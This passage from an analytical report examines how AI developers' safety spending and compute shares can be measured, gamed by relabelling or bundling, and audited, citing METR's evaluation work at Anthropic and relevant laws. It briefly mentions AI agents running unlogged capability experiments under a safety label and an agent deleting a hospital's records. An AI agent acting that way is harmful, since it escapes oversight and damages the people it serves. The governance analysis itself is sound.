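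Spillovers also affect how much a government loses by fixing a safety share in advance. In one part of Gan's model, a regulator must choose a constant split of compute before it knows how safety research works, while limiting how much service customers lose. In three of the 13 possibilities modelled, safety work also advances capability, with each unit of safety compute contributing as much as 0.2 units of capability research.

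In the model's main case, the regulator gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Gan compares the resulting risk of catastrophe with the risk that a regulator who knew the facts could achieve using a constant split. In the ten possibilities without spillover, committing early adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk across all the budgets and cases in the paper. With spillover, it adds as much as 5.9 points in the main case.

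The main reason is that spillover leaves room under the limit for more safety research. With spillover, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent also speeds up capability research by nearly 2 percent, so customers get better models sooner and lose less. A regulator who knew this would increase the safety share and bring the risk down to about 53 percent, while one committed to the original split can't. When spillover is the only change, the risk under the original split rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

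In this model, finding out whether spillover exists would remove the whole 5.9-point loss, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would remove none of it. This supports measuring how safety research affects capability, but the figures depend on assumptions. Gan takes the starting risk of 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes the 0.2 rate of spillover. For the comparison, Gan also assumes that the regulator can learn about spillover perfectly and at no cost.

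### What the test leaves out

A measure can track capability and still matter for safety. A medical assistant that makes fewer factual mistakes will harm fewer patients, even if it improved only because it is a bigger model. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but argue that such problems will probably shrink as developers build stronger models, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse. They add that a model can become more truthful and more useful to a weapon-maker at the same time, so the overall risk may not fall.

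This is a good reply for someone deciding which research to fund, but a hospital choosing a model should still care about its error rate, whatever the correlation.

The correlation can also hide a success. Suppose researchers invent a training method that makes models more honest, especially larger ones, and every developer adopts it. Honesty would then rise with capability, and an auditor who ran the correlation afterwards might dismiss the work that caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues would count this as a success, because researchers could move on to other problems. To credit the method fairly, the auditor would have to compare the same model with and without it.

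Benchmarks also miss research whose benefits come later. The 2024 study left out several areas that had no well-established benchmarks, including research on making models' workings transparent. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, while two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A project that prepares for a danger nobody has seen yet would therefore have almost no benchmarks to measure it.

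Even for known risks, a test score can be a poor guide to harm. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. After weighting these rates by how often real users make such requests, they estimated that the model would comply with about one self-harm request and seven involving hate or toxicity in every 100,000 queries. A small gain on a common type of request may therefore prevent more harm than a large gain on a rare one.

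In the invented ledger, the test could be applied to the $300 million of refusal training and the $250 million of preference training, since both are meant to change how a model behaves. That is $550 million of the $1,200 million total, and it includes none of the $160 million that passed both the overriding-purpose test and the counterfactual test. The test would leave the rest unjudged. Security protects the model's files without altering its answers, danger tests find out what a model can do but don't make it safer by themselves, and most interpretability and alignment research has no agreed score.

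It makes sense to report the other $650 million as untested rather than as a failure. Some of that work may become testable, as honesty did once researchers found a way to separate it from accuracy. For the rest, a funder would have to rely on other evidence, such as who controls the work and whether it would have happened anyway.

Negative results cause a similar problem. If a team spends a year on a method that doesn't make models more honest, the measured gain is zero, just as if the team had done nothing. Yet the result may save others from repeating the work. For example, Wang and colleagues at first seemed to find a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour in other agents' records and refusing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. That finding didn't make any model safer, but it could stop a developer from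 sacrificing one kind of safety for the other.

A funder could handle this by paying for a well-designed experiment whatever its outcome, if the team states beforehand what it will measure and what result would count against the method. The subtraction test would then apply only when a developer claims its work has made a model safer.

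## How a safety label can be gamed

All the tests above rely on records the developer keeps. Once a subsidy, a legal requirement or a reputation depends on those records, the developer can gain by changing them without changing the work. Casper and colleagues call this "creative compliance" and expect loose counting rules to give developers a strong incentive for it.

Gaming of safety labels by AI developers is so far mostly a prediction. A safety compute floor, which would require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research, is still only a proposal, so they have had no quota to evade. They also don't publish the project lists needed to check whether they inflate the safety figures they report voluntarily. The AI Futures Project, which has proposed such a floor, expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, partly because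 companies know more about their own projects. It suggests starting at about 5 percent of compute, which would be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Another of its options would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research, ideally with exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring. The group would drop those exemptions if companies could game them too easily.

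### Relabelling existing work

Suppose a new rule requires the company in the invented ledger to spend 15 percent of its research budget on safety. It reports 12 percent, which leaves it $300 million short. It already spends $300 million a year on ordinary reliability testing, which checks that the product doesn't crash or give customers garbled answers. The company moves this testing into the safety category.

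| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as safety ($ million) | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Other research ($ million) | 8,800 | 8,500 |
| Reported safety share | 12% | 15% |
| Additional spending ($ million) | 240 | 240 |

The company now complies, although the same engineers are running the same tests. Additional spending has fallen from 20 percent of the reported total to 16 percent.

Relabelling shrinks one category and enlarges another by the same amount, while the staff, suppliers and software don't change. An outsider can detect this only with figures for both categories. If the company publishes only its safety total, the $300 million looks like new effort.

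### What Chinese firms did for a tax cut

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured relabelling on a large scale. Under the InnoCom programme, firms that the government certified as high-tech paid 15 percent tax on their profits, while the standard rate from 2008 was 25 percent. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D) and meet some vaguer conditions, such as selling "high-tech" products. A firm just short of the R&D threshold could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more R&D.

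The researchers used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. The threshold varied with firm size, and firms clustered at the threshold for their size group.

| Annual sales (million yuan) | R&D needed, as a share of sales | Rise in reported R&D among firms near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
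| Under 50 | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

The last column gives the evidence of relabelling. Chinese accounting rules place R&D under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, business travel and equipment, but the tax records list R&D separately. If a firm calls a travel bill research, its R&D rises and its other administrative costs fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues plotted those other costs against R&D and found a sudden drop at each threshold. For large firms, the drop equalled 26 percent of the R&D they needed to qualify. The researchers found no drop when they checked each size group around the other groups' thresholds.

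A change in the law helped show that the tax cut caused the clustering. Before 2008, foreign-owned firms already paid low rates, and the large ones did not cluster at the threshold, which was then 5 percent for everyone. After the reform ended those low rates, the large foreign-owned firms began to cluster at the new threshold of 3 percent.

The drop alone isn't enough to work out how much reported R&D was relabelled, because firms chose whether to join the programme, and those that joined may have differed from the rest. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm could do more research, relabel other costs, or stay out. They adjusted it until the simulated firms reproduced the clustering, the drop in other costs, and the relationship between R&D and productivity. In the fitted model, relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average. The rest was real research,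 and the tax cut did lead some firms to do more of it.

The researchers acknowledge two innocent explanations for the drop. Some firms may really have shifted money from administration to research. Others may have started to count research they used to overlook, since they had to pass a special audit to join and so had a reason to keep better records. If either explanation accounts for part of the drop, the true share of relabelled R&D is presumably below 24.2 percent.

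In the study's simulations of other versions of the policy, larger tax cuts and lower thresholds drew in firms with more reason to relabel. Where relabelling was easy, an all-or-nothing threshold could produce real research more cheaply than a tax credit on every unit of R&D, because officials could concentrate audits on fewer firms. That advantage might not apply to AI, because there are so few frontier developers that officials could audit them all under either system.

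### Staff moves and bundled projects

A company can inflate its safety headcount in much the same way as its safety budget. Suppose it has 150 safety staff and transfers 100 engineers who prepare training data to a new "safe training" department. They keep their manager, tasks and deadlines, but the company can now report 250 safety staff. The engineers' code changes and performance goals would show that their work is the same. If 100 people had really left their old team, it would have missed deadlines, dropped projects or hired replacements.

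Anthropic's reassignment of more than 100 people may be entirely real, and the delay to its next model is consistent with training teams having lost staff. The reassignment would still be difficult for outsiders to verify. According to Mathur, Anthropic is also improving its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models learn, to make its models better aligned. An engineer could switch from building these tasks for capability to building them for alignment with little change in her daily work. An auditor would have to examine what the new tasks reward to tell the difference.

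Bundling means attaching a small piece of safety work to a large product project and labelling the whole project as safety. Suppose the ledger company spends $190 million on a product that lets AI agents handle customers' email, and $10 million on a monitor that watches the agents for harmful actions. It reports all $200 million as a "trusted agents" programme. Its reported safety spending rises to $1,400 million, or 14 percent of its research budget, although only $10 million of the programme went to safety work. The project's internal budget would show the split, since engineers need to know what each component costs. An auditor could also ask whether the company would still build the product if it cancelled the monitor.

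### Baselines, denominators and late promises

A company can exaggerate how much safety spending it has added without changing any safety project, for example by declaring a low baseline. Suppose a government pays for safety spending above what the company says it would have spent anyway. A company that had already planned to spend $1,200 million could declare a baseline of $900 million and claim the other $300 million as additional. Its budgets, hiring plans and chip orders from before the scheme began would contradict the declaration.

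Using last year's spending as the baseline stops the company from inventing a figure, but it can still choose when to spend. Suppose it alternates between $800 million and $1.2 billion a year. Under a 25 percent credit on any increase, which is one reading of the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would collect $100 million every second year while its average spending stayed at $1 billion. The signs would be spending that rises and falls in alternate years, with project starts and invoices bunched just after each low year ends. Real projects also start and stop unevenly, so a single jump would be weak evidence of gaming.

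The ledger company could meet the 15 percent rule without changing its safety spending by reporting a smaller research budget. If it transferred $2 billion of capability research to a joint venture with a cloud provider and stopped counting it, its research budget would fall from $10 billion to $8 billion. The same $1.2 billion of safety spending would then rise from 12 to 15 percent of the budget. A footnote might mention the new definition, or the research total might no longer match the audited accounts. Casper and colleagues would close a similar loophole in compute thresholds by treating legal entities that formally collaborate on a model as one developer.

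DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 is a documented case of counting costs narrowly in AI, though not for a safety label. In China, firms could have raised their R&D spending as a share of sales by under-reporting sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. The tax authority had invoices from the firms' trading partners, and managers may not have wanted to report low sales because sales were a measure of their performance. Managers at an AI developer would be less reluctant to under-report its research budget, since they seldom earn praise for higher costs.

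A company can also promise a large sum over a long period and leave most of the spending until the end. Suppose it pledges $1 billion for safety over five years and plans to spend $20 million, $30 million, $50 million, $100 million and $800 million. Readers of the announcement will assume about $200 million a year, but after three years the company has spent only $100 million without breaking its promise. Yearly budgets would reveal the plan. A pledge without yearly targets is a warning sign but not proof of gaming, because a new team needs time to hire and can't use a fifth of the money in its first year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute left the same uncertainty about timing.

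Delaying safety compute can do harm even if the company eventually provides all it promised. In Gan's model, a schedule that puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start and then tapers off lowers the risk of catastrophe to 51 percent. A constant safety share of about 15 percent costs customers the same in total but leaves the risk at 57.7 percent. A company that saved its safety compute for the end would presumably do even worse.

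### Real money, less safety

A company can meet a target without changing its work by relabelling existing projects or using a low baseline. It can also meet the target by changing its work in ways that add little safety or even reduce it.

A company can game a safety label by cutting unlabelled safety work to pay for labelled work. Suppose the ledger company's product engineers spend $300 million a year filtering dangerous material out of training data and double-checking models before release, and the company reports none of this as safety spending. It then cuts this work and uses the money for a new alignment institute. Its reported safety share rises from 12 to 15 percent, and every invoice from the institute is genuine. Total spending on safety hasn't changed, and models may be more dangerous if the old checks were catching problems that the institute doesn't study. Evidence of the cuts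 would appear in the product teams' records as shorter tests, skipped checks or more faults discovered after release.

A developer can cut testing time sharply without changing its published safety share. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators just days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers at the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models. The article doesn't suggest that OpenAI moved the money to safety-labelled projects, so it isn't evidence of gaming. But automated tests can use a lot of compute in a few days, so a company that switched to them could report the same or higher safety spending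 even if the tests were worse.

If a company must use a certain share of its chips for safety, it can meet the quota by rerunning old alignment experiments or having a model review logs that nobody will read. This raises the count of safety chip-hours without producing new knowledge. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown, 7 percent of compute is idle. If a company could fill all of that with safety-labelled jobs, it would add seven percentage points to safety's share of all compute without taking chips from any other use.

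The temptation to run filler jobs under a safety label depends on how scarce chips are. Gan reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, so filler jobs on useful chips would displace paying customers or research. Anthropic also warned in the filing that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to them. A company in that position could assign the unwanted chips to safety while giving up little. Filler jobs would probably run at low priority, increase just before a reporting deadline, and produce results that no one opens. Rerunning an experiment can be good science, so an auditor would need to ask what the team hoped to learn from the repeat.

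Quotas for other uses of compute have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project also proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of compute on outside customers. It warns that a company could have a customer generate training data with its models and send it back, so that compute reported as customer service would actually support capability research. It therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data.

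Under the same group's proposal, a developer could meet a safety compute floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This could support work the developer would never choose to do itself. But if a nonprofit gets 90 percent of its income from one developer, which also appoints half its board, the developer can report the donation as independent safety research while keeping much of its influence over what the nonprofit studies and publishes. It could even have the nonprofit do product testing that the developer's staff used to do.

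The developer can also overstate a donation of compute to a nonprofit by reporting its sale price instead of the cost of supplying it. If the compute would sell for $100 million but costs $40 million to supply, the donation looks two and a half times as expensive as it was. The nonprofit's public accounts may show its dependence on the donor and the names of its directors, while the donation agreement would show whether the donor can veto publications. Dependence alone is weak evidence of gaming, since many small nonprofits begin with a single funder. Withdrawal of the compute after the nonprofit published something critical would be stronger evidence.

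### Gaming or honest disagreement

The ledger company might sincerely believe that reliability testing is safety work. An AI agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records does harm, and better testing could prevent it. Even safetywashing, as Ren and colleagues define it, doesn't require intent to mislead.

The dispute over Glass.ai's count of safety staff raises the same doubt. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say people across their companies contribute to safety. They may believe in this wide definition or use it only because it is convenient.

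The timing of a change in definition helps to distinguish an honest change from gaming. If the ledger company started counting reliability testing as safety a month after the 15 percent rule passed, the rule probably explains the choice, but it can't if the company had done so for years before anyone proposed the rule. An honest company that changes its definition would also recalculate its earlier figures. Suppose the wider definition gives 15 percent for both this year and last year. Publishing both figures would show that the company had made no new effort, while leaving last year's figure at 12 percent, as calculated under the old definition, would suggest an improvement that never happened.

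Consistency is harder to fake when a definition can hurt a company as well as help it. Suppose the ledger company tells the safety regulator that its reliability testing exists to prevent harm, and tells investors in the same year that the testing exists to win business customers. Both could be partly true, but if the company always picks whichever description benefits it more, it is probably gaming the label. A rule that sometimes lowers the company's own figure, such as Anthropic's rule of counting ties as capability research, is evidence against gaming.

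A safety share just above the threshold is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. A company that honestly meets a 15 percent rule may well aim for 15.1 percent, and some of the Chinese firms that clustered at their thresholds had really increased their research. An auditor would learn more by finding out where the last $300 million came from. New hires, new experiments and chips moved from a product team would suggest a real increase. If the only change was a new code in the accounting system, the auditor could ask for the messages in which managers decided on it. Messages about which tests prevent harm would suggest an honest disagreement over what counts as safety work, whereas a request to find another three percentage points before the filing date would be strong evidence of gaming.

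## What auditors, regulators and insiders can check

An auditor with access to a developer's records could catch much of this gaming. The procedure below combines Dean and Larsen's proposal for compute disclosures with ordinary auditing practice, and nobody seems to have carried it out in full at an AI developer. Suppose a company says that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety last quarter, and that it counts a job as safety work only if it helps safety more than capability.

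### From the company's records to an outside conclusion

| Step | What the auditor can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Chips owned and rented, suppliers' invoices, power bills | How to convert different chips into one unit |
| Job logs | Who started each job, on which chips, for how long, with what code and data | Whether a gap in the logs is innocent |
| Project labels | Who assigned each label, and when | Whether the company's definition of safety work is sensible |
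| Reclassified sample | How often independent reviewers choose the same label | How to label work that serves both aims |
| Interviews | Whether staff describe the work as the label does | Whether they are candid |
| Approval documents | What managers wrote when they approved the work | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Total compute is the easiest figure to check because suppliers hold matching records. Suppose a company logs 100 million chip-hours of research, 6 million of them for safety, but its invoices and power bills imply another 5 million that it didn't log. Even if all 5 million went to capability research, the safety share would fall only from 6 to 5.7 percent. Chips the auditor doesn't know about are a bigger problem. If a partner ran another 50 million chip-hours of the company's capability research on its own machines, the true share would be 4 percent.

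Dean and Larsen count this use of outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most, and want companies to say explicitly that they aren't doing it. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors.

Chips also differ in speed. If the safety jobs ran on chips half as fast as the others, 6 percent of the chip-hours would be about 3 percent of the computing. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish the ratios they use to convert between chip types.

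For each research job, the proposed log would record the owner, chips, time, code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without those links, an auditor could miss capability experiments run by an agent that a safety-labelled job had started. The auditor would also want the label each job had when it began, because the developer would need to explain a batch of labels changed shortly before the disclosure.

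Interviews help when the code is ambiguous. An auditor can ask an engineer what result would have made her stop, or whether a product team was waiting for her work. She may answer more freely without her manager in the room. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The auditor can then compare the answers with approval documents, ideally ones written before anyone had a reason to want the safety label.

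An audit also needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. The share of compute spent on safety is easier to audit than a claim that a model is safe, provided the company publishes what it counts as safety work. A successful audit would show that the company applied its definition within some margin of error, but not, by itself, that the work wouldn't have happened anyway or that it reduced risk.

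### Sampling 200 jobs

The auditor can't read the code behind every job, so she draws 200 of the safety-labelled jobs at random. A job that used twice as much compute is twice as likely to be drawn. She mixes in some capability jobs and hides all the labels, so that her reviewers can't guess how the company labelled each one. The reviewers decide that 30 of the 200 weren't safety work under the company's own definition.

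Because larger jobs were more likely to be sampled, finding 30 mislabelled jobs out of 200 means about 15 percent of the safety-labelled *compute* was mislabelled. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Going two standard errors either side gives a 95 percent range of roughly 10 to 20 percent. The correctly labelled safety work therefore used about 6 × 0.85 = 5.1 percent of research compute, with a range of 4.8 to 5.4 percent.

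If she had given every job the same chance of being picked, she would have had to weight the results by size. Suppose the 200 jobs used 1,000 chip-hours and the 30 mislabelled ones used 400 of those. Then 15 percent of the jobs but 40 percent of the compute would be mislabelled.

This sample shows only where the company claimed too much. To find safety work that the company labelled as something else, the auditor also has to sample the other 94 percent of research compute. Suppose she draws 200 jobs there and finds that two were safety work. One percent of that 94 percent adds 0.94 percentage points to the estimated safety share, bringing it back up to 6 percent.

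But two jobs are too few for a reliable estimate. The true error rate could be from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, which would add between 0.1 and 3.4 points to the safety share. A sample of 2,000 with 20 such jobs would narrow the addition to between 0.5 and 1.4 points. An auditor needs a large second sample to estimate the true share, but can skip it if the only question is whether the company exaggerated.

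These ranges account only for random sampling error. Suppose a strict reviewer rejects 60 of the original 200 jobs and a lenient one rejects 10. The strict reviewer would put the safety share at 4.2 percent and the lenient one at 5.7 percent, a wider gap than the sampling range. Sampling more jobs wouldn't narrow that gap. The auditor could have both reviewers classify every sampled job, then publish how often they disagreed and describe the hardest cases.

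The 30 project descriptions that Dean and Larsen suggest would show readers roughly what the company counts, but 30 is too few to estimate the error rate reliably. If five of them looked wrong, the true rate could be between roughly 6 and 35 percent. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could reliably verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it is more than the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities research in their illustrative breakdown. An audit could then be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research but not to confirm a small safety share.

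### What chips and cloud providers can show

Auditors and regulators can use hardware records to establish how much compute a developer had without relying on its word. Chip makers know how many chips they sold, cloud providers know how many they rented out, and electricity meters give a rough idea of whether the chips were running. Cloud providers aren't always neutral, though, because some have invested in developers. Amazon and Google, for example, both own stakes in Anthropic.

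Regulators can apply some rules using these records alone. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule, issued on 16 November 2026, on renting compute to Chinese companies. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if the centre gives such companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The government can apply this rule by learning who rents how much compute, without knowing what they run on it.

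The pattern of chip use can sometimes distinguish training from inference, which means running a model. A big training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while work for customers rises and falls with the time of day. But reinforcement learning combines the two, because the model generates huge numbers of practice answers (inference) and then learns from them (training). Dean and Larsen put practice answers in the same category as evaluations and internal coding agents. Someone who saw only the load on the chips might not be able to tell a test for dangerous capabilities from reinforcement learning for the next product.

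A cryptographic attestation can show which software ran. Some chips can sign a statement that contains a fingerprint of the software they loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A developer could record the fingerprints of each job's code and data when the job ran, and show the files to an auditor months later. If the fingerprints matched, the auditor would know that nobody had swapped the files since. She could also rerun part of the job to check that it gave about the same result.

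None of this shows what the job was for. One team might train a model to refuse requests about nerve agents, while another trains the same model to close more sales. The two jobs may use identical chips and software and differ only in their training data. An auditor who read the data could tell them apart. Even with perfect attestation, she would have more trouble classifying a third job that trained the model to follow instructions, because that helps both safety and sales.

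### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic gives an idea of how much an outside group can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the pace of the company's progress, not its safety spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. An audit of a safety label would need some of the same data.

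METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure gave 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with good access, the result depended heavily on the analysts' choices, as would the result of an audit that classified jobs.

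Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public risk report for August described the speed-up from AI as large but short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement may have been literally true, but METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). An auditor could compare a published safety share with internal estimates in the same way.

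Outsiders can't repeat METR's work, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding the share of compute used for safety, which Anthropic has already published for one week.

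Bot Mutiny reports that the study was meant to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site and the Associated Press story doesn't mention the check, so the report needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Anthropic may have run short of time or expected an unwelcome answer, and outsiders can't tell which. Either way, no one outside the company seems to have verified Anthropic's 6 percent figure.

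### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators are a separate programme. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called on other frontier developers to do the same. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that he compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. It adds that a company can take this step alone, whereas an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law.

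A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give METR this access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged documents. The exclusion of privileged documents could matter for an audit of a safety label, because a company could ask its lawyers to lead the discussion of what to count as safety, and the records might then be privileged.

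Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. METR, at the highest level, has employee-like access and similar publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level with a review of one chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and in October was in early talks with several other organisations.

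Donations fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. Accenture is a commercial firm, so Anthropic presumably pays it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, which experts quoted by NDTV regard as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

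The evaluators' remit covers only part of safety spending. Anthropic said in September that they would monitor key metrics such as the ones it had just published, which include how it allocates compute but not how much money it spends on safety or how many staff work on it. By early December 2026 METR had been inside the company for about seven weeks, but no embedded evaluator appears to have published a check of the compute split. The November study doesn't count as one, since McCandlish said it began well before the programme and was separate from it.

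Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would fail the independence rules that accountants have to follow. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the November study team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

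METR's published criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported the company's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

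The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for asking about a loan, whereas METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR also said that its methods at the time of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) wouldn't have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. This matters less for counting chips, where a friendly auditor and a hostile one should get the same number, than for deciding whether an experiment on instruction-following was safety work, where they may well disagree.

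### What employees can report

Employees often know why a job ran. If managers told the ledger company's accountants to recode $300 million of reliability testing as safety work, the accountants would know when the instruction came and what reason the managers gave. Researchers would know if a product team had taken their chips before a launch. Few employees see the company's totals, so their evidence is most useful for helping an auditor or regulator decide which records to request.

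California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. An accountant who learned that other work had been relabelled as safety might not be covered, and such relabelling isn't necessarily a catastrophic danger. Other state laws give broader protection to employees who report lawbreaking.

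Securities law covers more people. Anyone can report a possible breach to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. Companies can't use confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. This could matter at AI developers, since OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened to take away staff's vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024 after they became public.

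Federal protection specifically for AI staff is still a proposal. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin lists it among the measures that might attract large majorities in both parties, but is less sure of this than of support for stopping China from stealing models.

### What the laws require

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very small compared with what Anthropic spends on compute.

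New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further by requiring outside audits of large developers. Such an audit would check whether a developer followed its framework, so it would cover safety spending only if the framework mentioned it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing safety spending. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that their management will give the people responsible for managing serious risks adequate staff, money and computing resources. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, and not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities. The code doesn't set a minimum share of spending for safety or require companies to publish the amounts. The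 European Commission, which has had enforcement powers over the most capable models since August 2026, could ask a company for documents that show how it decided what was adequate.

None of these measures appears to require developers to publish their safety spending, but a developer could voluntarily disclose it in a document that these measures cover. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first put their compute disclosures in the framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. A false figure in the framework might violate SB 53, and an employee covered by the law could report it with legal protection. Dean and Larsen expect that executives who faced penalties would check the figures more carefully before signing them. They also warn that executives could still lie, and staff could mislabel work without the leadership knowing.

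### When a false claim breaks the law

A false safety figure can break securities law if it would matter to a reasonable investor. To prove fraud, the SEC or an investor generally has to show that the company knew the figure was wrong or was reckless about it. If an important false figure appears in the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public, however, investors who bought those shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed a registration statement before its shares began trading in November 2026.

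Suppose the ledger company told investors in its registration statement that 12 percent of its research budget went to safety, but its finance team had calculated 9 percent under the same definition. Investors would have a plausible case if they could show the difference mattered to them, for example because a large customer's contract required a minimum safety share. A slogan such as "safety comes first" would be much harder to sue over because courts usually consider such language too vague for investors to rely on.

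Most disputes over a safety label would fall between these two examples, because what counts as safety work is partly a matter of opinion. In a 2015 case about the drug-services company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it didn't believe the opinion, or if it misled investors by leaving out facts about how it formed the opinion. By that standard, the ledger company could defend a broad definition of safety work that it had explained. It would have more trouble if it had adopted the definition to reach 12 percent and hidden that an internal review had rejected it.

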